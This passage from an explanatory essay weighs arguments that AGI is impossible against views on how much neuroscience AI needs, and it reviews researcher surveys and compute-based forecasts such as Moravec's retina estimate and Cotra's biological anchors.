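William Rapaport, an AI researcher at the same university as Smith, thinks premise 4 conflates the claim that no known mathematical method can model complex systems with the claim that no method ever could (*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, 2024). The book's argument depends on the second claim, but he argues that the book gives evidence only for the first.

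Turing showed that a program solving the halting problem would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof. They say that modelling complex systems would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance would never happen. Rapaport replies that even great physicists can be wrong about what later mathematicians will discover. He also points out that a textbook Landgrebe and Smith rely on describes complex systems as "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that nobody can understand them.

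Rapaport then asks why the model has to be so good. Landgrebe and Smith say that a self-driving car needs the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, but human drivers don't have that. A balloonist can fly without calculating the motion of each gas atom, and would find that information distracting. Rapaport thinks AGI has to perform within the range of human ability, which an imperfect model might do. He compares the book's argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

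This is a good answer to the claim of impossibility, but it doesn't show that AGI is feasible, let alone close. A limit of present mathematics could last for centuries. In 2024, Rapaport himself doubted that statistical language models would be enough without other methods.

Landgrebe and Smith have since moved some way towards his reading. In their 2026 essay, they consider an argument from physics that a brain could in principle be simulated, because it obeys physical laws and a powerful enough quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system. They reply that this is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They claim that nobody can obtain the equations or the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which they call "in-practice unobtainability". They don't claim that the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if someone knew them.

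The argument from physics doesn't show how to build AGI. The difficulty of measurement mainly affects people who want to copy a brain, and it is a different kind of obstacle from the halting problem, which would stay unsolvable even with perfect measurements.

### The argument from non-ergodic systems

The 2026 essay also restates the case in terms of ergodicity. In an ergodic system, watching one example for long enough gives the same averages as watching many examples at once. The essay borrows an illustration of what happens otherwise from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 in each round, with equal probability:

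average across many gamblers: (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05 per round

typical result for one gambler over time: √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95 per round

After 100 rounds, the expected amount is about 130 times the starting money, because a few people become enormously rich. A typical gambler has about half of one percent of the starting money left, so the average is a very poor prediction of what any one gambler will end up with.

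Landgrebe and Smith connect this to machine learning. A network that does well on test data can be relied on to do well on later cases only if they come from the same distribution. They argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing cases outside any earlier sample, so no training set can be adequate.

The point about guarantees is correct, but a system can succeed without a guarantee. People also learn from a past that differs from their future. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond suitably to new situations without preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. They are materialists, so they think the brain does this by physical means, presumably without a complete model of the world. They still have to explain why a computer couldn't do the same.

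The gambling example is also easy to model, even though it is non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith accept this but say that real complex systems lack the example's regular patterns. Non-ergodicity alone, then, does not make a system impossible to model, and the argument depends on how much regularity human life contains. Language models have learned a great deal of that regularity from text.

### Forecasting the weather and producing weather

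Small errors grow quickly in many complex systems. As quoted by Rapaport, the book says that approximate models must fail because their results "will deviate exponentially from reality". *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) lists this sensitivity to starting conditions among its premises.

Weather is the standard example. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days:

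error after t days = starting error × 2^(t/2)

After 20 days the error has grown about a thousandfold. Measuring today's weather ten times more accurately would extend the useful forecast by less than a week (2 × log₂10 ≈ 6.6 days). No realistic improvement in instruments would let anyone predict whether it will rain in Leeds on a particular afternoon next year.

A modeller can still run the same kind of program for a simulated year. It will produce cold winters, warm summers, and storms of roughly the right size and number. The storms will behave like real ones, though none will arrive on the right date. The program can therefore produce typical weather without predicting the weather's exact path.

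*Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares a computer's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast. The comparison fits uploading if the aim is to predict what a particular person will think next year. AGI is more like a simulated year of weather, because it has to behave as some competent person might. If real brains are as sensitive as the one in Izhikevich and Edelman's simulation, changing one spike in a person's brain would soon change their thoughts but wouldn't make them less intelligent.

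Another point in the 2026 essay is that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path and still be unable to forecast an open environment. The same distinction answers this point, since every human being has the same limits.

The comparison with weather is incomplete, because a climate model only needs plausible storms, while a doctor's advice has to suit the particular patient. "Typical behaviour" must therefore mean behaviour that fits the situation, which is harder to produce than a general resemblance. Feedback makes it easier. Forecasters correct their models with new observations several times a day, and a doctor can ask another question or change a treatment that isn't working, so neither has to get a whole year right in advance. But meteorologists know the main equations for moving air, and nobody has equations like that for good judgement, so a skeptic can accept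 the distinction and still think AGI will be very hard to build.

### How Landgrebe and Smith answer recent AI

Landgrebe and Smith made a more testable version of their claim in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They argued that AGI would have to emulate how people behave in dialogue, that there can be no mathematical model of this behaviour, and that AGI is therefore impossible. The 2022 book added that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation.

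Chatbots now hold long conversations on most subjects, although they still make mistakes that a person wouldn't. In *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, a reply to Rapaport and other critics, Landgrebe and Smith say that language models don't understand what they read or write and only calculate likely sequences of symbols. That may be so, but the 2019 argument was about behaviour, and a system could behave well in a conversation without understanding it.

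Their 2026 essay addresses performance more directly by criticizing the tests. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to prevent this, when it was released, while similar models scored over 70% on the old test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer tasks were also longer and harder.

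These are good reasons to distrust some scores. The essay concedes that they don't show the abilities are absent, and it doesn't discuss the results on FrontierMath's hardest problems or ARC-AGI-3.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests using continually renewed material kept out of training will show that machines can't cope with sequences of words or symbols they haven't seen before. Taken literally, this is already false, because machines cope with long messages from users, and almost all of those are new. They probably mean new kinds of situation, and in that case GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games counts against the prediction.

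They could answer that a game with fixed rules is a logic system, much as the 2022 book said of Go. But then they couldn't use one of their own examples, from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues found that the accuracy of "reasoning" models collapsed as puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi got bigger. The Tower of Hanoi has fixed rules too, so the models can't have failed because the puzzle was a complex system.

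A fairer test would be open-ended work, such as managing a small office for a year while staff, customers and regulations change. If AI systems kept failing at this long after they had mastered closed tests, Landgrebe and Smith's position would be much more plausible. Reliable success would refute premise 2, premise 4 or both.

### Nicolelis on computability

Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist known for experiments at Duke University in which monkeys moved robotic arms with their brain activity, made the stronger-sounding claim in 2013 that the brain is not computable and that no engineering can reproduce it. He argued that the brain's most important features come from unpredictable interactions among billions of cells, and compared this unpredictability to the stock market's. In *The Relativistic Brain* (2015), he and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel added that the brain combines spikes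 with continuous electromagnetic fields, which a digital computer can't reproduce exactly.

In mathematics, a problem is "not computable" if no program could solve it, even with unlimited time and memory. Something unpredictable can still be computable, since very short programs can produce chaotic behaviour. The stock market is also an odd example, because programs that can't predict it still do much of the trading.

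The argument about fields is more specific. A computer stores a continuous quantity to a limited number of digits, so it always makes a small error. But as Sandberg and Bostrom argued about brain emulation in general, an error smaller than the brain's own random noise shouldn't make a noticeable difference. Nicolelis would need to show that thinking depends on differences finer than that noise, which nobody has done. Even better evidence would be people reliably doing something that provably no program can do, such as solving the halting problem in every case, but nobody has shown that people can do this.

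Part of his claim is that no number of computer chips would create consciousness. That could be true without limiting what the chips can do. His claim bears on AGI where he extends it to abilities such as creativity and intuition, but AI systems have solved research-level mathematics problems, which is evidence against this part of it. Since chatbots became popular, he has called AI neither artificial nor intelligent because only living organisms, he says, have intelligence. This defines intelligence but doesn't identify a task that AI will fail.

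### Jaeger on living agents

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), Johannes Jaeger of the University of Vienna starts from what makes something alive and describes three differences between organisms and algorithms.

Organisms make themselves. A cell's metabolism produces proteins and fats, which fold and assemble into working parts, including a membrane. The membrane controls what enters and leaves, and so maintains the conditions the proteins need to fold and work. Because the cell has to keep doing this to survive, it has a goal that nobody gave it, whereas an algorithm's goals come from the people who design, train or use it.

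Organisms also don't separate software from hardware. Engineers keep the two apart so that one computer can run many programs. In a cell, the molecules that read the genes are products of those genes.

Finally, organisms live in what Jaeger calls a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading, and most problems have no clear definition. An algorithm's "small world" contains only well-defined problems, each with a starting point, a target and a limited set of possible steps. He argues that no algorithm can get from one to the other, because a program searching for what is relevant needs instructions on where to look, and those instructions must already reflect some idea of what is relevant.

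Jaeger's points about self-manufacture and goals concern agency. He includes setting one's own goals in his definition of general intelligence, so a system that only pursues other people's goals can't meet it. The definition used here doesn't require this. A tax adviser works towards clients' goals, and the work still takes intelligence. AGI would have to choose its own intermediate steps, but it wouldn't need final goals of its own.

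The "large world" argument does concern tasks. Jaeger accepts that algorithms can beat people at well-defined problems, but says they can't compete at tasks that require common sense, a response to ambiguity or a new way of looking at the problem. He notes that even a bacterium can pick out what matters, because evolution gave it ways to tell food from poison. But the bacterium didn't have to define relevance first. Natural selection supplied a rule that works well enough, and training might do the same for a network. Jaeger would say that nothing matters to a network because it isn't trying to stay alive. That may be true, but a network could still be good at finding the relevant facts without caring about them.

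Jaeger was writing about the language models of early 2023, and some later results fit his view. He had already listed long mathematical proofs among the things algorithms do well, so success at research mathematics doesn't contradict him. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to reconcile with his view because the player has to discover the goal, although the designers chose that goal.

Better evidence against Jaeger would be a system on an ordinary computer that could take a vague request, such as finding out why a company's customers are leaving, and work out over several months which questions to ask. It would also have to notice if the company had misunderstood its own problem. If he called even that mimicry, his claim would no longer be about what machines can do.

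He is more cautious than Landgrebe and Smith about the word "impossible". He grants that programs can imitate some of the ways living things produce themselves, and calls AGI "extremely unlikely" within the current approach to AI. If anyone creates it, he expects it to come from a biology laboratory.

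## How much neuroscience AGI needs: the range of views

People who think a computer could match human intelligence disagree about how much neuroscience is needed to build one. Some researchers think AI developers have already borrowed enough from the brain, while at the other extreme a few people think only a copy of a brain would work. AI's history offers some guidance, because it shows what engineers took from neuroscience and what they managed without.

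### What AI took from the brain

The artificial neuron is the clearest example of what AI has taken from neuroscience. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as simple logical units, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron added weights that changed with training. *The Computational Lens* (2023) lists both the perceptron and convolutional networks, which recognise images, as ideas AI borrowed from biology.

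Convolutional networks go back to experiments on cats, in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many cells in the visual cortex respond to an edge at a particular angle in one small patch of the visual field. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, credit this work with inspiring networks that search every part of an image for small patterns. This design needs far fewer weights than one that connects every unit to every pixel. For a 200 × 200 image, a layer of 40,000 fully connected units would have 1.6 billion weights. A 3 × 3 convolutional filter has nine, which the network reuses at every position. Engineers added that reuse themselves, since neurons in different parts of the cortex have their own synapses and can't share them.

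Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, has a more tangled history. It grew largely out of psychologists' experiments on animals. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a method called temporal-difference learning, in which the system predicts future reward and keeps correcting its prediction. Leaving out a factor that discounts distant rewards, the correction is:

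error = reward received + future reward predicted now − future reward predicted a moment ago

Suppose a light always comes on before a drop of juice, which counts as a reward of 1. At first the animal predicts nothing, so the juice produces an error of +1. After training, the light produces the +1 error because it is the first sign of juice, and the juice produces none. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is −1. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found much the same pattern in monkeys' dopamine neurons, which fired in a burst at the unexpected reward, later fired at the signal instead, and fell quiet when the reward didn't come.

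In this case the equation came before the neural evidence. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Patel suggests that engineers usually find a method that works before neuroscientists notice something like it in the brain. His guest Marblestone, who used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, thinks the dopamine research was part of the reason DeepMind pursued temporal-difference learning. But he accepts that the best theories in computational neuroscience seem to have come largely from AI. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*, Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020) likewise recommend that neuroscientists use a newer form of reinforcement learning as a source of research tools and hypotheses.

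Memory research also had some influence on AI. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) credits studies of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming memories, with inspiring "experience replay", in which a network stores past events and trains on them again. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already used the technique in 1992, so the biology may have done more to encourage its revival than to supply the idea.

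Two methods central to today's systems were inspired much less by the brain. Backpropagation comes from calculus, and brains probably don't use it in anything like the engineers' form. The transformer, the network design behind large language models, weighs earlier words by how much they matter for predicting the next one. Zador and colleagues loosely trace this mechanism, called attention, to attention in the brain. But Middlebrooks (2024), in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, quotes Zador calling transformers "almost a counterexample" to the successes of NeuroAI, the field that uses findings about brains to design AI and AI to model brains. Zador said transformers bear very little resemblance to anything he expects to find in a brain, and succeed because they suit current graphics chips. Those chips do many calculations at once, and a transformer can process all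 the words of a training text in parallel.

Steve Potter, a neuroengineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked in both fields and had built robots controlled by living rat neurons. Yet in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Steve Potter* (2015), he struggled to think of higher-level ideas that AI had taken from neuroscience. He offered two broad examples. One was Rodney Brooks's robots, whose legs responded directly to sensory signals and coordinated by sending one another messages, though Potter wasn't sure that Brooks had got this from neuroscience. The other was chips and cameras that send information in pulses, as nerves do.

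The published interview consists of summary notes on one person's recollections, but it is still telling that Potter didn't think of convolutional networks, which would have been a good answer to the question. He blamed the weak connection between neuroscience and AI partly on a lack of interest, guessing that about 20 of the roughly 30,000 people who attend the Society for Neuroscience's meeting wanted to create human-level AI. He nevertheless expected neuroscience to become much more useful to AI, for example by showing how a bee avoids collisions. He thought engineers would borrow one element at a time rather than wait for a full understanding of the brain, which is largely what has happened so far.

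### No more than AI already has

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the usual source for the view that AI needs no further help from brain science. Sutton reviews 70 years of AI research and finds the same sequence in several fields. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a simpler method that can use far more computing power overtakes the program.

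Sutton argues that designers should build in only general methods of discovery, chiefly search and learning, and let the machine discover the rest. He cites chess, where a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. About twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go through search and self-play, which made most of the earlier human knowledge irrelevant. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in facts about words and the vocal tract.

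Sutton's essay specifically criticizes building "how we think we think" into AI systems. A chess player's account of their own reasoning is not a measurement of their brain, and a learning rule that neuroscientists found in the cortex would be the kind of general method Sutton wants. He also notes that modern vision systems keep convolution, but in 2020 a team at Google went further in his direction, showing that a transformer without convolution could match the best convolutional networks if it trained on enough images.

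In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argued that today's language models are a dead end because they imitate what people have written and don't learn from the results of their own actions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, seems to think they will become AGI. An episode list published with *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* describes him as thinking that AGI is just a few years away, and anyone who expects it that soon is presumably relying on something close to present methods.

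The best argument for this position is how much those methods can already do, including research mathematics and playing unfamiliar games, with little recent help from neuroscience. Sutton's historical cases are less conclusive because chess and Go have exact rules and allow unlimited practice, and speech researchers had large collections of transcribed recordings. Repairing an unfamiliar machine or bringing up a child offers none of these advantages. The position would fail if AI still could not learn such tasks from experience after several more years of growth in computing and data, and a method taken from the brain then made it possible.

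### A few missing principles

Marblestone thinks AI researchers have copied the wrong part of the brain, or at least neglected an important one. He runs Convergent Research, which supports the brain-mapping group E11 Bio, so he has a professional interest in the question. In the interview, released by the Dwarkesh Podcast in December 2025, he divides a learning system into its architecture, learning algorithm, starting weights and loss functions (the scores that training tries to reduce).

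AI researchers tend to prefer simple loss functions. For a language model it is usually:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

A model that gives the right word a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it a 1% chance has a loss of 4.6. Marblestone suspects that evolution built a much more elaborate system, in which different brain areas have different loss functions that switch on at different stages of development. These would act as a curriculum, making a child attend to faces at one age and to speech at another.

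This raises a puzzle about how genes can attach a reward or a fear to something evolution never encountered. Marblestone relies here on a theory from Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, mainly the cortex, and a Steering Subsystem of older regions with built-in reactions. Marblestone's example is a fear of spiders:

1. The Steering Subsystem has its own crude vision. When it detects something small and dark skittering towards the body, it triggers a flinch.
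2. Other cells, perhaps in the amygdala, learn to predict the flinch a moment before it happens.
3. These cells get their information from the cortex, which has learned concepts such as "spider".
4. They therefore come to respond to the word "spider", or to a remark that there is one on your back, although the genes specify neither.

The genome only has to supply the crude detector and the wiring for the predictor, and learning extends the reaction to new cases. That would help explain how a small genome can produce such varied motives. Marblestone also cites surveys of cell types in the mouse brain, which found many more unusual types in the older regions than in the cortex. Innate circuits need cells with distinct chemical labels so that the right ones connect, whereas a general learning network can repeat the same few types.

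This is suggestive, but the older regions also control hunger, body temperature and hormones, and those functions would require many specialised cells even if the regions had nothing to do with learning. The atlases show where the genome specifies the brain in detail, but not whether that detail speeds up learning.

Marblestone also weakens his own case by pointing out that language models learned language without eye contact or social instincts, so a system's starting point may change which drives it needs. He thinks a powerful system might need little more than curiosity and some interest in others, and perhaps less if it has already trained on text. If he is right, AI could become AGI without most of the brain's reward signals. His main reason for studying the Steering Subsystem is safety, since human-like ethics may depend on many more of the brain's built-in drives than intelligence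 does.

His other candidate is a more flexible kind of prediction. A language model predicts the next word from the earlier ones, but an area of cortex may be able to predict any missing part of its input from any other part, such as what a dog looks like from its bark. When Patel asked why engineers couldn't train a network to fill in every kind of blank, Marblestone answered that this might be the way to do it. The principle could therefore require only a modest change to existing methods.

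Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and three colleagues made a more general case in a 2017 review, *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that neuroscience can suggest new algorithms and help validate existing ones, because a method that brains are found to use is probably worth more effort. They didn't think engineers had to copy the biological details. The same year, a DeepMind team tried to stop networks from forgetting old tasks by limiting changes to the weights that mattered most for those tasks, an idea based on how some synapses become harder to change. The method worked on sets of small tasks, but it hasn't enabled large language models to keep learning for years.

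Researchers could test this family of views by building the proposed reward signals into a network and comparing it with an ordinary one of the same size, trained with the same data and computing power. If the network with the added signals learned no faster, that would count against Marblestone's hunch. If a network with only simple loss functions learned new jobs from as little experience as a person needs, the missing principles wouldn't be necessary.

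### A sustained research programme

In a 2023 paper, Zador and 26 co-authors, including Marblestone and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, call for a much larger effort to find the principles of biological intelligence and apply them to AI. They propose an "embodied Turing test" to measure progress. A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. The new test uses artificial animals, which pass if their behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the real animal. An artificial beaver would have to build dams, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees.

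The work would roughly follow evolution, from worms and flies through fish and rodents to primates. Researchers would put AI controllers into simulated bodies with realistic muscles and skeletons, then compare their movements with recordings of living animals. The first skills would be moving towards food and away from threats, and each stage would build on the last. Like Zador's 2019 paper, the plan assumes that human intelligence would be a fairly small step once AI had matched animals, although AI's success at research mathematics is already evidence against that.

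The paper makes a better case on physical skill, where animals remain far ahead, and on energy. It says that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours. That would run a 20-watt human brain for about 5,700 years. But training happens once and millions of people can use the result, while a brain also benefits from evolution's long, energy-intensive search. High energy use makes AI expensive, but it doesn't show that AI can't become general.

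The test also requires more than competence. A robot that built stronger dams than a beaver in half the time would fail, because its behaviour would distinguish it from a real beaver. That requirement makes sense for scientists who want to model beavers, but an AGI wouldn't have to share a beaver's habits.

The 2022 preprint *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* asks for money for brain research, and most of its authors work on the brain. It also lists company ties for 13 of them, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Numenta. These interests don't all favor the same view, since several of the companies also make conventional AI.

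Numenta has pursued a programme of this kind since 2005. Its co-founder Jeff Hawkins, a co-author of the 2023 paper, thinks the cortex consists of many thousands of similar columns. In his theory, each column learns its own models of objects by tracking where its input comes from as the body moves, and the columns settle on an answer by something like a vote. This would explain why the cortex looks much the same throughout. After two decades, however, no system based on Hawkins's theories has matched mainstream networks across a wide range of tasks. This poor record is not decisive, because Numenta has had far less money than the companies that build those networks.

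Funding for such work has grown. Astera (2025) committed more than $600 million over ten years to a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, known for her research on how the brain recognises faces. *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)* describes a 2024 workshop at the US National Institutes of Health with talks on dendrites, computing with glia and ideas from insects. This range of topics suggests that the field hasn't settled on which features of the brain AI most needs.

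The argument for a programme on this scale would be far weaker if engineers gave robots the physical skills of a mouse using only more data, better simulators and bigger networks. It would be much stronger if a controller based on a rat's brain circuits let a robot cope with an unfamiliar house after an hour's practice, and conventional systems with the same body could not.

### A working theory first

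The neuroscientist and AI researcher Dileep George co-founded Numenta with Hawkins and later started the AI company Vicarious. In his episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Dileep George*, he says that anyone who wants to build a brain has to understand how it works. He criticises the Blue Brain Project for adding more and more biological detail to a simulation without a theory of what the parts were for. If the simulation doesn't do what a brain does, the builders have no way to find the fault and can only add more detail.

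A realistic-looking result does not reassure him either. He says large networks of model neurons tend to oscillate whatever else they do, so a modeller can adjust the settings until the rhythm matches a real brain's and still have learned little. He compares the project to taking an excellent model of one transistor and trying to build a microprocessor by connecting thousands of transistors through guesswork. To build a working microprocessor, an engineer has to understand logic gates and how to make them from transistors.

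George proposes working back and forth between biology and engineering. Researchers would take a finding about the brain, work out what purpose it could serve, and build a model that performs the task. Gaps in the model would suggest new experiments. In one of his examples, recordings show that when people see a textured triangle on a textured background, the visual cortex identifies the triangle's edges first and then fills in the surface. This gives a designer a hint about the order of the steps, but not a complete method.

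At Vicarious, George used this approach to build a system that broke text CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, says the system needed about as little data as a person. It succeeded on a narrow problem, and mainstream networks later handled a far wider range of problems.

The fruit fly simulations are a partial counterexample to George's criticism. Their builders had no general theory of the fly's brain, yet the models predicted much of its feeding circuit. But the builders had a map of the fly's wiring, while the Blue Brain team had to guess most of their model's connections. George's objection is therefore strongest where measurements are poor, as they are in mammals. It would be refuted if someone built a mouse emulation that learned and behaved like a mouse, and nobody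 had a theory of how it did so.

Even if he is right about brains, the conclusion about AGI doesn't follow. He says people need a theory to build a brain, but language models didn't come from an attempt to build one.

### Copying nearly everything

The most demanding view is that AGI requires a detailed copy of the brain. Hardly anyone who builds AI defends this view. Landgrebe and Smith think that AGI would require emulating the brain, but they use this to argue that AGI is impossible.

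More people think copying a brain would be *enough*. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) lists brain emulation among the proposed routes and cites Ray Kurzweil's estimate that it would take about 10¹⁹ calculations a second (10¹⁶ signals at synapses, with 1,000 calculations for each). Copying is attractive because brains are already intelligent, so an accurate enough copy should be too, even if nobody has discovered how intelligence works. But Kurzweil, emulation's best-known enthusiast, also thought that a computer could do the same jobs as the brain's regions without modelling every part, and that this would take only 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a thousandth as many.

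A single AGI built without copying the brain would refute the claim that copying is necessary. Nobody has built one yet, but each ability that machines acquire without a brain model leaves fewer abilities that might require copying.

### What researchers say in surveys

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked people which approaches "might contribute the most" to developing "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a system that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom contacted 549 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and 100 of the most cited authors in the field. They received 170 responses.

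| Approach | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine several mental abilities in one system | 42.0% |
| Algorithms that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| A method that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

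Algorithms from neuroscience ranked slightly above neural networks, hardware and large datasets, which together drove the next decade's progress. The gaps are small, however, and the question was about what would help, not what was necessary. Müller and Bostrom included it partly to make people think before giving dates, and said the particular options didn't matter much.

Opinion on brain emulation depended heavily on whom Müller and Bostrom asked. Support was 46% among people from the AGI conferences, which the two had hosted or organised, and zero among the 29 top-cited authors who replied. The overall figure of 29% therefore reflects the mix of respondents as much as opinion in the field.

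Müller and Bostrom also published earlier votes from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, held for AI's fiftieth anniversary. One question was when people would understand the basic operations of the human brain well enough to create a "machine simulation of human thought". Of 89 voters, 6% said people already understood them well enough, 29% said it would take a hundred years or more, and 21% said it would never happen. On a separate question, 41% of 123 voters thought machines would never simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. If the two groups of voters were similar, some of them must have expected science to understand the brain well enough but still doubted that a machine could do everything the brain does.

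In a more recent survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey accompanied a report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025). The Decoder reports that the survey had 475 participants, 67% of them academics and 53% in North America. The report's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before AI's recent results in mathematics and unfamiliar games.

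The question behind the 76% didn't mention brains, though people sometimes read the result as support for brain-inspired AI. A researcher who thought AGI needed one new algorithm from mathematics would have given the same answer as one who thought it needed a map of the mouse cortex. None of these polls sampled neuroscientists as a group, either, so we can't tell from them whether people who study the brain think AI needs more of their help.

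### Changes of position since 2024

Few of the people named here have publicly changed sides since 2024. Zador comes closest, though he changed his mind earlier. He told Middlebrooks in November 2024 that until the week he first used ChatGPT, he had insisted that no language model would be any good without "grounding", meaning experience of the physical world. He had argued about it with people at DeepMind and Google who were already using such systems, and he now says he was wrong.

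Zador's test question had been what would go wrong if someone made shoelaces out of uncooked spaghetti. An early version of ChatGPT failed it, but GPT-4 could explain the problem at length. He concluded that language is closer to a closed system than he had thought, so a machine can answer almost any question in words by learning from words. He still supports NeuroAI, and now looks to the brain for ways to balance many goals, learn from less data and use less energy.

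In February 2026, George left Google DeepMind to lead AGI research at Astera, which promised the effort more than $1 billion over the following decade. Judging by his public statements, his opinion has not changed. McCaleb, Astera's co-founder, expects transformers to keep producing remarkable results, but he argues that commercial money concentrates on them so heavily that other designs, including brain-inspired ones, get too little attention. This argument for funding a wider range of designs would be reasonable even if present methods had a good chance of reaching AGI.

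Marblestone is less certain than the title of his interview suggests. He told Patel that he wasn't strongly claiming that language models can't get to AGI, and that he hadn't really worked on AI since they took off. He said he would have been confident that AI was on the right path if more brain-like systems had produced the same abilities, because theory and results would then have agreed. Instead, the results look good to him but the design seems wrong, and he isn't sure whether to trust the results or the theory.

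## How timeline forecasts depend on these assumptions

Two people who agree on every finding in neuroscience can still forecast AGI dates decades apart, because they disagree about how much of that neuroscience is needed to build AGI. A few forecasters have quantified their assumptions about the brain, so anyone can check how much each assumption affects the date.

### Moravec's retina

In the early 1970s Hans Moravec worked on robot vision with a computer that did about a million operations a second, far too few for even simple stereo vision in real time. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec thought AI mainly lacked computing power, so he tried to estimate how much a brain has.

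His best-known method starts with the retina, because engineers can already do part of its job. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) sets out the steps:

1. The retina checks about a million points for edges and movement, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per check, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
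3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴.
4. If the price of computing keeps falling as it has for a century, a $1,000 machine will reach 10¹⁴ in the 2020s.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled up by number of neurons instead of volume, and got 10¹³. *The Universal Robot* compares that to ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers.

In 1988, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have the power needed for human-level AI by around 2010. People often summarise this forecast as human-level AI by 2010, but he didn't think anyone would use such a rare machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. He cared more about when the hardware would become cheap, which he expected around 2020 to 2030. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robot brains to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

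His hardware forecast held up well. Several supercomputers had passed 10¹³ operations a second by the early 2000s, and by 2025 a $2,000 gaming graphics card could do about 10¹⁴. Nobody has built a human-level mind on one of those cards, so McCarthy was at least right that hardware wasn't enough.

Moravec's dates also depended on how closely a machine has to imitate the brain. His estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions a second allows only about 1,000 for each neuron, which he said was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was counting on functional replacement, in which efficient programs would do the work of a thousand neurons at a time. If he had thought AGI also required simulating ion channels, which Sandberg and Bostrom estimate takes 10²² FLOP/s, he would have needed 10⁸ times as much computing power, or about 27 more doublings. Even with a doubling every 18 months, that would have pushed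 his dates 40 years later.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec calculated the computation needed to run a brain-like system, but today's AI systems need far more computation to train than to run. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to include training. She was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That isn't quite the same as AGI, though transformative AI would probably have to be about as capable as people.

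*Biological Anchors*, a long 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains her method. A biological anchor is a quantity taken from biology that serves as an estimate of how much computation AGI would need. Cotra used six estimates of the training required with the methods of 2020:

| Anchor | Training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³⁰ | 20% |
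| Neural network, medium horizon | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%, which leaves 10% for the chance that none of the six is right.

The lifetime anchor treats childhood as a training run. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (Carlsmith's central estimate) for about 10⁹ seconds does 10²⁴ FLOP in total.

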